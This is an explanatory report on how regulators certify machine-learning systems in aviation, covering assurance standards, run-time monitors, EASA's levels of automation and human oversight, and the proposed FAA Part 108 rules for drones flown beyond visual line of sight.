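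**Development assurance** controls how engineers build the system. The FAA and EASA accept the same software standard, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. It assigns software a level based on how severe the effects of a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). A higher level requires more reviews, more testing and more independence between the people who write the code and those who check it.

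Regulators accept the level as a good enough reason to leave programming errors out of the probability calculation, although it is not a failure rate. Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability, on the ground that their results did not merit confidence, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In effect, a prescriptive rule about process fills the gap in a performance-based rule about results.

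The same hazard can call for different levels on different aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition leads to level A on a large passenger aircraft. It may require only level C on many light aircraft, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes industry standards for aviation equipment.

Learned systems fit this process badly. Besides the broken link between requirements and weights, test coverage is a problem. For conventional code, testers measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, because any untested part might contain a fault. In a neural network, nearly every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for companies that make helicopters and avionics. Schumann and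 Holzapfel (2022) call some of the incompatibilities between traditional design assurance and machine learning fundamental.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the controls to the data and the training. Applicants must document where the data came from, show that it represents the system's operating conditions, and bound how much performance could drop on data the model has never seen.

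To show with 95% confidence that a vision system misreads no more than one image in a million, a tester needs about three million representative images without an error. Successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so they count for much less than the same number of independent images. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* gives rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as examples.

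**Redundancy** means having a second way to do the job if the first fails. It works well against hardware faults, since two separately powered computers rarely fail at the same time. It works less well against software errors, which come from human reasoning, because separate teams can make the same mistake.

Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be up to about one in a hundred.

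John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Longer testing doesn't easily expose the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, a tester could watch for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

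I expect learned systems to be worse in this respect if developers train two networks on the same data, because both would inherit its gaps.

A **run-time monitor** is a separate program that checks a system while it operates, and is usually much simpler than that system. It can check the inputs to see whether the aircraft is still within the operational domain, the declared conditions in which the system has been shown to work. It can also check the outputs against safe limits. If a check fails, the monitor disconnects the system and hands control to a simpler backup or to the pilot.

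The monitor is attractive because engineers can write and verify it by conventional methods, which they can't do for the network. The formula stays the same, with the monitor and its backup in place of the person. If a learned component produced a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours (again an invented figure), the monitor and backup together would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of those commands to reach the target.

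Whether a monitor can do that depends on how easily a simple program can recognise a bad output. If a system recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, the monitor can catch the error with one comparison. If a camera-based landing system lines up smoothly with the wrong one of two parallel runways, every command it gives is within limits, and the monitor would need an independent source, such as satellite position, to detect the error. A monitor that trips too readily creates a different problem, because each false alarm may hand the aircraft to a pilot who was not expecting it, and the result then depends on *r* again.

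Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is following work on run-time monitors as a possible means of compliance, but that it does not lower the assurance level for a learned component merely because the component is part of a larger system. That limits how much certification work a monitor can save.

**Service data**, the record of how a system performs in operation, can reveal problems that testing missed. Regulators have relied on it before, as when they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport based on engine records. EASA expects AI systems to record data so that the manufacturer can keep assessing safety and investigators can reconstruct accidents.

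However, the length of a failure-free record limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. Ten million hours without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, a rate no worse than about three failures per 10 million hours. The record also covers only the version of the system that produced it. Retraining may change a network's behavior in ways that nobody can identify from its weights, so the manufacturer needs to justify applying the old record to the new version. Even when moving an unchanged model to new hardware, the manufacturer needs to analyze which assurance steps to repeat.

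### What has got through so far

The FAA has agreed on a way to certify at least one learned function. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes, which the pilot can accept or reject. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial, at level D. The company described the network, its training data, the conditions it was designed for and its test results. The FAA then recorded the agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, a document for settling new certification questions on a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements without relief. One source for this account, Cofer, works for Collins.

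A bad recommendation from this function wastes some fuel or takes a moment of the pilot's attention. The case shows that evidence about a network can fit into the existing process, but it reveals little about functions that would have to act correctly when the pilot cannot.

### The unfinished standard

The industry is trying to establish a common method in a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, with regulators taking part. The document is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software, so that a manufacturer could satisfy the FAA and EASA with one set of evidence.

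The standard treats the trained model and the processing of its input and output data as one unit with its own requirements. Developers manage the data, train and verify the model, build it into the aircraft's software or hardware, and then check that the installed version still performs as the trained one did. That last check matters because the aircraft's processors are much more limited than the computers used for training.

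According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It will go no higher than level C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems. On an airliner, that excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The first issue might in principle have more scope on light aircraft, where level C is sometimes enough for a catastrophic condition. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

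The FAA's more basic reservation, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed system, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how fully the data covers the valid range of inputs. The same choice between prescriptive and performance-based rules arises in assessing the model. A process is easier to audit, but measurements of the model are more direct evidence of whether it meets the safety target. With failure rates this low, neither is likely to be enough alone.

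Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a consultation that August, when the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026. By late October, *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft and gave a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting documents, which include worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, is June 2027.

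The first issue also leaves out human factors. A separate subgroup is preparing a report on them, which was also still a draft in October. A manufacturer that followed the first issue would therefore have evidence about *f*, the rate at which the automation fails, but would need other evidence to establish *r*, the chance that a person recovers from a failure.

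## What would Europe's proposed AI rules ask of the human at each level of automation?

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have over a decision, and what it asks of the people involved depends on the level. Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, builds on that guidance and is the first draft of rules. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent.

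None of these documents is binding, but the concept papers already affect individual projects. EASA wrote in Issue 2 that it may refer to the paper in a certification review item, a document that settles a new question on one project. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that certification projects were already applying the first two papers through special conditions.

### Who decides at each level

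According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, EASA places a system on the scale by asking whether a person interacts with it directly, then who makes the decision, and then how much authority the system has. Level 0 covers software that analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. Each of the other levels is split in two.

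| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person, with better information | Nothing to override, because the system doesn't act | Working with the system |
| 1B, decision support | The person, with the system's advice | The person can ignore the advice | Working with the system |
| 2A, cooperation | The system takes some decisions towards the person's goal | The person, at any moment | Working with the system |
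| 2B, collaboration | Person and system, towards a shared goal | The person, at any moment | Working with the system |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system | A person at a distance, after an alert | Remote |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system | Nobody during the operation | Absent |

Two invented cases show how the rows differ. In the first, fog closes an airliner's destination airport and the flight has to divert. In the second, two aircraft in one controller's airspace are converging at the same altitude.

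At Level 1A, the system might show the fog and the aircraft's remaining range on one map, and the crew would work out where to go. In the control room, it would highlight the two converging aircraft and leave the solution to the controller. At Level 1B, the system would rank the possible airports or suggest that one aircraft turn ten degrees left, but the captain or the controller would still choose. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options, seems to belong at Level 1B, since the company insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

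Level 2A is the first level at which the system acts. The captain might pick the diversion airport and let the system plan, enter and fly the route while the crew watches. A controller might set the order of arrivals and let the system send speed instructions to achieve it.

At Level 2B, the person and the system share an understanding of the situation as well as a goal. For example, while the captain deals with an electrical fault, the system could run the diversion, work out that the fault makes the chosen runway too short, and propose another. An air traffic controller and a system could divide the traffic between them and change the division as traffic increases.

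At Level 3A, the system would divert and land the aircraft, or keep traffic apart, and would call someone elsewhere if it met a problem it couldn't resolve. At Level 3B, it would have no human to call for help with such problems.

In the terms used earlier, a Level 1B system has a human in the loop and a Level 2 system has a human on the loop. *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on AI in critical infrastructure, adds a looser form of oversight, "human in command", where people set the goals and limits in advance. At Level 3B, that is about the only oversight left. Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said of an earlier version of the scale in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that none of the levels would "fully escape human oversight", because full oversight of the design phase is mandatory for all of them.

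The scale does not set the number of people, so a Level 2 system could be used with one pilot or two. The EU's two-pilot requirements for commercial flights would still apply to an airliner with a Level 3 system. Each level describes a system rather than a whole aircraft, so one flight deck could have both a 1A traffic display and a 2A taxiing function.

The scale also fits collision avoidance poorly. TCAS issues an instruction and the pilot carries it out, which looks like Level 1B, but ICAO's procedures leave the pilot much less choice about following it than that level suggests. Who decides therefore depends on the operating rules as well as the system's design.

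Responsibility becomes unclear towards the top of the scale. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 keeps the person predominantly responsible at Level 2B but puts the system in charge at Level 3. This does not settle who is legally responsible. In a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) listed "Who remains responsible" for decisions under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask applicants. Until the law changes, the pilot in command remains legally responsible by default.

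### When the person is somewhere else

EASA appears to have moved the boundary between Levels 3A and 3B. Aviation Week described Level 3A as having a person who supervises the system and overrides it when safety requires, and Level 3B as having a system that nobody can override. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also separates the two levels by whether a human can override the system. In Proposed Issue 3, EASA calls Level 3A remote oversight, and the person intervenes only when the system raises an alert.

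That affects *r*, the chance that a person recovers from a failure. Let *a* be the chance that the system raises an alert when something goes wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the person recovers after an alert, and *q* the chance that the person notices the failure unaided and recovers. Then:

*r* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system raises an alert for 95% of failures, that an alerted person recovers from 99% of them, and that a crew watching the instruments catches half of the silent failures. The crew would recover from about 96.5% of all failures. A remote person who only responds to alerts would catch none of the silent failures, so the recovery rate would fall to about 94%, and the share of unrecovered failures would rise from about 3.5% to 6%. To match the 99% recovery rate in the earlier example, the remote person would need an alert for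 every failure.

For Level 3B, EASA proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful person. That system closely resembles a run-time monitor and has the same difficulty detecting bad decisions that look normal.

Proposed Issue 3 also introduces a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally looked at what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level reduced by one step. An EASA board would judge each claim, and the credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower the level below a fixed floor. On an airliner, a function whose failure would be hazardous normally needs level B. Reducing that to level C could in principle bring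 some of these functions within the scope of the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324.

A company could gather evidence by running a system in "shadow operations", where it processes real situations without controlling anything. This would help measure how often the system errs, but would reveal less about how people respond to those errors, because nobody would be depending on the system.

### From the AI Act into aviation law

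Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* adds that the oversight measures include, where relevant, operating limits that the system cannot override, and that overseers need competence, training and authority.

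Article 14 affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the same Act, which amends the Basic Regulation. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. This covers rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so aviation rules could achieve the aim of Article 14 by a different method.

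EASA's task under Article 108 is rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, divides it into four parts:

1. a general framework that answers Section 2 of the AI Act
2. generic acceptable means of compliance and guidance
3. changes to the rules in the areas Article 108 names
4. changes in other areas, such as airports

The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including the rules on controller licensing, drone operations and air operations. The air operations rules contain the two-pilot requirements. The person's role under the AI framework will therefore have to fit with the roles these texts already set. The listing doesn't show that EASA plans to change the number of pilots.

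Delegated oversight will be a hard test of this route. Article 14 concerns oversight by natural persons, but EASA intends its independent oversight system, which is a machine, to satisfy it. EASA could argue that the people who design the overseer and set its limits exercise oversight through it, or that the duty to take Article 14 into account allows an equivalent. A critic could reply that Article 14 requires people who can act while the AI system is in use, and that Level 3B has none.

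The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The aviation rules will have their own start dates, so the Act's new dates do not determine when aviation companies must comply with Article 14's aims. The delay may take some pressure off EASA to finish the aviation rules.

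### Outcomes and fixed features in the draft rules

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA calls its contents "detailed specifications", which, like acceptable means of compliance, are not binding on their own. Binding requirements would come with the second proposal, which will link the specifications to existing aviation regulations.

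EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 2, so Issue 2's human-factors chapter is a good guide to what EASA wants from designers. The chapter covers explanations for users, teamwork between person and system, the style of the interface, and the handling of errors and failures. EASA separates operational explainability, which gives users such as pilots the right information at the right moment, from the fuller account of a neural network that engineers and accident investigators need.

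The statements that Halldale collected from EASA and from the training company CAE show how the draft mixes the two kinds of rule.

| Requirement | How EASA frames it |
|---|---|
| Users understand the system's limits and can safely intervene | Outcome |
| Training and test data represent the operating conditions | Outcome |
| The organisation measures performance and detects deviations | Fixed duty, but the organisation defines the indicators |
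| The organisation keeps traceable records | Fixed duty |
| The system does not go on learning in service | Fixed prohibition |
| AI systems stay below a set level of criticality at first | Fixed limit |
| A person can override a Level 2 system | Fixed feature, built into the definition of Level 2 |

A system that acts by itself counts as Level 2 only if people can override it, and the draft covers nothing above Level 2. A manufacturer therefore can't leave out the override by offering a better safety result, and would have to wait for Level 3 rules.

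An inspector can quickly check that an override exists and works. It is much harder to establish the outcome, which is whether a person would use it in time. In the earlier example of the faulty height sensor, the pilot had an override throughout, but nothing on the display indicated a reason to use it.

### Is a human "in the loop" enough?

In the September paper, EASA said that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asked for a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also acknowledged that people may trust a system too much or too little.

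EASA's own requirements are uneven when measured against that statement. A designer can install alerting and override features, and an applicant can meet the training and responsibility requirements on paper. Only recovery depends on what the person achieves, and the paper gives no figure for how often or how fast people must recover. It does suggest that authorities ask whether the human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". That is the right question, but an applicant could answer it with a training syllabus and written assurances. To make it a real requirement, a regulator would have to ask for trials in which crews face unexpected failures, and set a pass mark.

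The levels also give credit for keeping a person in the loop. EASA adjusts the depth of its requirements to an application's criticality and level, so a system that recommends a diversion at Level 1B can face lighter requirements than one that carries it out at Level 2A. That is reasonable if the crew weighs each recommendation. If crews accept every recommendation within seconds, the Level 1B system has much the same effect on the flight as the Level 2A system. It stays at Level 1B, however, because EASA classifies it by the role the designer assigned to the crew, before any habits form in service.

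A similar assumption may enter through software tools that companies use on the ground. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone or something verifies its outputs fully and independently. A tired engineer who approves a long list of outputs would not meet this strict condition, but their signature might look the same as one given after a proper check.

EASA has at least tried to treat over-reliance as a design problem. In November 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* showed regulators how the agency was matching its ethics objectives to the AI Act, including Article 14. The objectives include the risk that people lose their skills and the gap between the skills they have and those they need. EASA was moving over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, where designers have to address it through the interface.

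Oversight can also come from people who are not operating the system at the time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air traffic control case in which supervisors continually test the AI, collect the errors that controllers in different sectors report, and decide in which situations to use it. Safety engineers then trace the causes of these errors and turn them into technical specifications. Supervisors and engineers can spot patterns that no single controller would see, but they can't rescue a particular flight, so their work complements the controller's role rather than replacing it.

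### What pilots and companies said

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, fundamentally disagrees with the scale. It told Halldale that people "must remain the sole decision-making authority", and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2 would give AI such authority, since EASA describes it as a progressive release of partial authority. The ECA's position would therefore allow Level 1 but rule out Level 2, the other half of the NPA.

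The ECA also argues that an AI system may stop answering at the edge of its operational domain, or invent an answer without warning the user. This is a good argument against relying on alerts at Level 3A, because the system won't report a failure it doesn't detect. The argument is weaker against Level 1, where the pilot can compare the advice with other information, and weaker still if an independent monitor checks whether the system is outside its domain. The ECA wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aviation system. EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety expectations, but they disagree about whether any standard of proof would justify handing over a decision.

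CAE's regulatory team described the proposal more favourably, citing its high-level, technology-neutral requirements and the obligation to assess risks before applying for authorisation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He said that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects 3B approvals in 2050. Approval depends partly on evidence and changes to operating law, which better AI models would not necessarily speed up, so these dates may be realistic even though AI is developing quickly and EASA is already drafting Level 2 rules.

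EASA surveyed aviation professionals on AI ethics in 2024 and 2025. Two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the AI scenarios in the survey, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Because rejecting a single scenario was enough to be counted, there could still be broad support for assistance tools. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, an article on passengers' trust in AI-assisted flights, reported that the professionals accepted AI for analysis and assistance. They wanted clear rules on responsibility and a way to intervene in important automated decisions.

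EASA planned to survey the public on similar questions in 2026, using five scenarios that include drones landing themselves and airliners taxiing autonomously. It asks whether an operator must be able to intervene at any moment. EASA has said the answers will inform its guidance but will not decide whether it certifies a system.

### Where the proposals stand

The NPA consultation was due to last three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025) and closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). It had also not yet published its second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general framework to individual aviation domains. Comments on Proposed Issue 3 closed on 12 August. EASA's schedule for this phase runs to 2027.

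As of December 2026, no EU aviation rule requires a Level 2 system to have an override or assigns a remote overseer to a Level 3 system. An applicant who wants approval sooner has to agree on conditions with EASA for each project. Soudain said that EASA was working on several AI certification projects and might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026.

### The American and British approaches

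The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned from learning AI without regard to how much authority a system has. A frozen network that flies the aircraft and one that suggests an altitude fall into the same class, and the severity of a failure determines how much proof each needs. Existing rules on equipment and crews define the human role.

The two agencies also describe the relationship between person and machine differently. EASA's Level 2B is based on a shared goal and shared awareness of the situation, much like those of a human crew. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's rejection of an AI copilot, and the difference could matter to a manufacturer seeking approval from both agencies. A design that EASA accepts as human-AI teaming might need a different argument for the FAA, one that uses the same trials but doesn't claim that the system is a teammate.

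Britain has a strategy for regulating AI in aviation but few AI-specific rules so far. The strategy, published by the CAA (2024), follows the government's performance-based approach, which applies five general principles across all sectors. The two challenges it identifies are proving that the software is reliable and making sure people and AI work well together, for example when pilots move from flying to supervising. Like EASA, the CAA leans towards systems that stay frozen in service because they are more predictable. It also expected the EU's AI Act to influence British products through shared technical standards.

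In 2026–28 the CAA plans systemic reviews and mandates for new rules. It thought AI alone might not require changes to primary legislation, but that high degrees of autonomy very likely would. In 2023 the CAA and the transport ministry asked the Law Commission of England and Wales to review aviation law on autonomy. The review could bring the question of who is responsible to Parliament before any aircraft reaches Level 3.

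## What changes when a drone rule no longer requires a pilot for each aircraft?

Part 107, which includes eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, normally requires each small drone to have its own remote pilot in command, who must be able to see it. In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a separate set of performance-based regulations for flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Part 108 would not require a pilot certificate for these flights and would allow one person to oversee several drones.

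The proposal covers flights at or below 400 feet for work such as package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load, about as much as a small two-seat aeroplane. Lower-risk operations would need a permit. Larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a fuller FAA review and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

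### Who takes over the pilot's duties

Part 108 would divide the remote pilot's duties among the company, two of its employees and the drone's own software.

| Duty | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for safety | Remote pilot in command | The company, through its operations supervisor |
| Watching the flight | Remote pilot, sometimes helped by an observer | Flight coordinator, for one or more drones |
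| Avoiding other aircraft | Remote pilot | Mostly the drone and a traffic data service |
| Proving competence | FAA certificate | The company's own training and checks |

The operations supervisor would make sure that flights comply with the regulations and the aircraft's limits, and that staff are trained. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* assigns this person overall responsibility for safety and security. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, quotes the FAA as calling the supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft", which is close to the traditional language on the pilot in command. A pilot in command has that authority over one flight and follows it from start to finish, whereas the supervisor would have it over the whole fleet without directly handling any aircraft.

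Flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft. They would need five hours of supervised experience on the specific make and model, and five hours in every 12 months to stay current. Neither they nor supervisors would need an FAA certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* points out that the company would define most of the training itself.

This also changes what the FAA can do after a mistake. It can suspend a careless pilot's certificate, but a coordinator would not have one, so the FAA would have to rely mainly on fines and the company's permit or certificate. That would give the company a strong reason to train its staff well, but a coordinator fired from one company could find the same work at another more easily than a pilot with a suspended certificate could.

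Coordinators would have to intervene when necessary to keep conditions safe. Part 108 drones would use what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, which limits a person's control of the aircraft and reduces the need for a person to stay in the loop. Intervening would therefore usually mean ordering the drone to hold, land or return, not flying it by hand. The drone would also have to stay stable by itself in abnormal conditions, such as bad weather or an equipment fault. In the terms used earlier, the coordinator is a human on the loop. The fact sheet sets no time limit for the coordinator to act.

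### How many drones can one person watch?

The proposal has no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a white paper by an aviation lawyer (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions, and the FAA would judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones. The limit is therefore performance-based, with the manufacturer's ratio and the FAA's review as checks on the company's judgment.

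A simple calculation shows why the emergency half of that test matters more. Suppose each drone needs a person's attention once in ten flight hours, for three minutes. These figures are invented. If *N* is the number of drones, λ the rate of requests per drone and *t* the time each one takes, the chance that another drone asks for help while the coordinator is busy with the first is:

1 − e^(−(*N* − 1)λ*t*)

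| Drones per coordinator | Chance that a second request overlaps the first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 39% |

The formula assumes that the drones have problems independently, but a thunderstorm or a mobile network failure could affect all of them at once. With 20 drones, the coordinator would then reach the last one after 57 minutes, by which time most small drones would have run out of battery. The safe ratio therefore depends largely on what each drone does while it waits. One coordinator might manage 20 drones that can find a clear place and land without help, but two may be too many if each needs a decision within a minute.

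A company that tests its ratio of aircraft to coordinators only on ordinary days would learn little about how coordinators handle a failure that affects several aircraft at once. It would have to simulate such a failure without warning the coordinators.

ICAO's standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft allow only one aircraft per remote pilot in command, so a Part 108 operator could not simply extend a many-drone operation across a border.

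### What the company could choose, and what it could not

The FAA calls Part 108 performance-based, but several of its limits are fixed numbers.

Collision avoidance is one of the more flexible parts of the rule. Drones would have to automatically detect aircraft that broadcast their position, and avoid them, but the manufacturer could choose the equipment. Companies would also keep drones apart by using automated data service providers, which the FAA would approve under a new Part 146. A company could be its own provider or hire one.

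Before a flight, the operator tells these services which blocks of airspace the drone will pass through and when. The software looks for overlaps with other drones' plans so that operators can resolve them before take-off. During the flight, it checks whether each drone is keeping to its plan. The EAA (2025), an association of recreational pilots and aircraft builders, objects that such a service separates drones only from each other and has no connection to air traffic control. According to the FAA's summary, the services would have a wider role that could include separation from crewed aircraft.

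Airworthiness requirements would also be flexible. Instead of getting a traditional airworthiness certificate, a manufacturer would test its design against industry consensus standards that the FAA has accepted and declare that it complies. As with an acceptable means of compliance, those standards would set much of what the rule requires in practice, so the declaration's reliability would depend on their quality.

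The fixed parts include limits on working hours. Operations staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 a week, and would need ten hours' continuous rest in every 24. The daily limit is high for a monitoring job, given that American air traffic controllers normally work no more than ten consecutive hours.

The largest fixed element is a scale of five population categories. The FAA would take its population counts from LandScan USA, a dataset developed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Pilot Institute summarises the scale as follows.

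| Category | People near the flight | Main added condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from uninvolved people |
| 2 | 10 or more within a mile | No control links on certain unlicensed radio equipment |
| 3 | 25 or more within a mile | Compare flight plans with other drones |
| 4 | 100 or more within half a mile | Hold a certificate, not just a permit |
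| 5 | 2,500 or more within half a mile | Detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast |

Permits would also limit weight and fleet size. A package-delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each, in Category 3 or below. A farming permit would cover up to ten drones of up to 1,320 pounds each, in Category 1.

An inspector can check all this quickly. The drawback is that better equipment would not change which requirements apply to an operator. A company whose drones carried parachutes and had never crashed would need a certificate for Category 4, just as a new company would.

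### One delivery under both rules

Suppose a hospital wants to fly sterile instruments to its own clinic, five miles away across a suburb, in a 20-pound drone.

Under Part 107, a hospital that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight first has to ask the FAA to waive the line-of-sight limit. It has to explain how it will keep the drone away from people and aircraft when nobody can see it, and the waiver comes with conditions. On the day of the flight, a certificated remote pilot takes charge, checks the weather and the route, and gives way to every crewed aircraft. The pilot remains responsible if the drone loses its control link. The hospital would also need a waiver of the one-drone limit to have the same pilot fly two drones at once.

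This route works only because the hospital is moving its own property. Drone delivery companies, which carry other people's goods for payment, have instead used exemptions and the Part 135 rules for small air carriers.

Waivers do not scale well. Pilot Institute gives the example of a pipeline company managing 20 of them to keep its inspections running. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the drone software company Airspace Link counted only about 240 operators with BVLOS permission.

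Under Part 108, the hospital would apply for a package-delivery permit at least 120 days ahead. If the suburb falls in Category 3, a permit would be enough and would last 24 months. The application would give the boundaries of the flying area, the approximate number of daily flights, and the procedures for a lost link. The hospital would also need a security programme from the Transportation Security Administration, which would vet the staff. The drone would have to come from the United States or a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement.

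On the day, the coordinator releases the flight after the data service has found no conflict with other drones. Halfway through the flight, an air ambulance broadcasting its position approaches the drone, which detects it and gives way. The coordinator may be watching several other drones and may learn of the manoeuvre only from an alert. If the drone develops a fault and lands in a park, the hospital must report the unplanned landing to the FAA. The hospital's records name the people assigned to the flight, but the hospital and its supervisor, not a pilot, are responsible for what happened.

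The permit would also cover tomorrow's flights within the approved area. The hospital would need a certificate if it later added a clinic in a Category 4 neighbourhood.

The air ambulance caused little trouble because it was broadcasting. Much of the opposition to Part 108 concerns aircraft that are not.

### Who gives way to whom

At present a small drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have priority unless the other aircraft was:

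- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a transmitter many aircraft carry, or through a portable equivalent that the FAA calls electronic conspicuity
- arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- over a Category 5 area

Under the FAA's proposed rule, drones would have priority over all aircraft in "shielded" areas within 50 feet of structures such as power lines, bridges and pipelines, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025). The association, whose members spray crops at very low altitude, considers this the most dangerous provision and had hoped that drones and other aircraft would share the duty to see and avoid each other.

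The proposal thus removes a pilot's duty on the drone side and adds one for pilots of other aircraft. The pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to spot a small drone and move out of its way. If a helicopter at 100 knots meets a drone flying towards it at 50 knots, and the pilot notices the drone a quarter of a nautical mile away, the pilot has six seconds to avoid a collision. The drone would have a flashing light but would not broadcast ADS-B. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the comments, reports that pilots called this a "one-way visibility gap" because the drone can detect equipped aircraft electronically, but their pilots cannot detect the drone the same way.

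AOPA (2025), which represents private aircraft owners and pilots, argues that the FAA misunderstands how many crewed aircraft fly at these heights, and calls reliance on electronic conspicuity unsafe and unfeasible. Helicopter, firefighting, air ambulance, ballooning and parachuting groups joined its submission. They object that the proposal abandons the old principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way, under which a drone that can turn almost on the spot would yield to a balloon that can hardly steer. Daleo, who reports on drones for *FLYING*, writes that the Air Line Pilots Association also fears more risk to crewed aircraft.

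Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the proposal in a comment to the FAA, arguing that it has strong safety margins and enough redundancy to keep the risk to crewed flights about as low as is reasonably possible. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that the regulation was needed because of a January 2025 collision in which a drone punched a hole in an aircraft fighting wildfires in California. The collision gives the proposal limited support because the drone was in airspace the FAA had already closed, and someone who ignores a closure may also ignore a permit rule.

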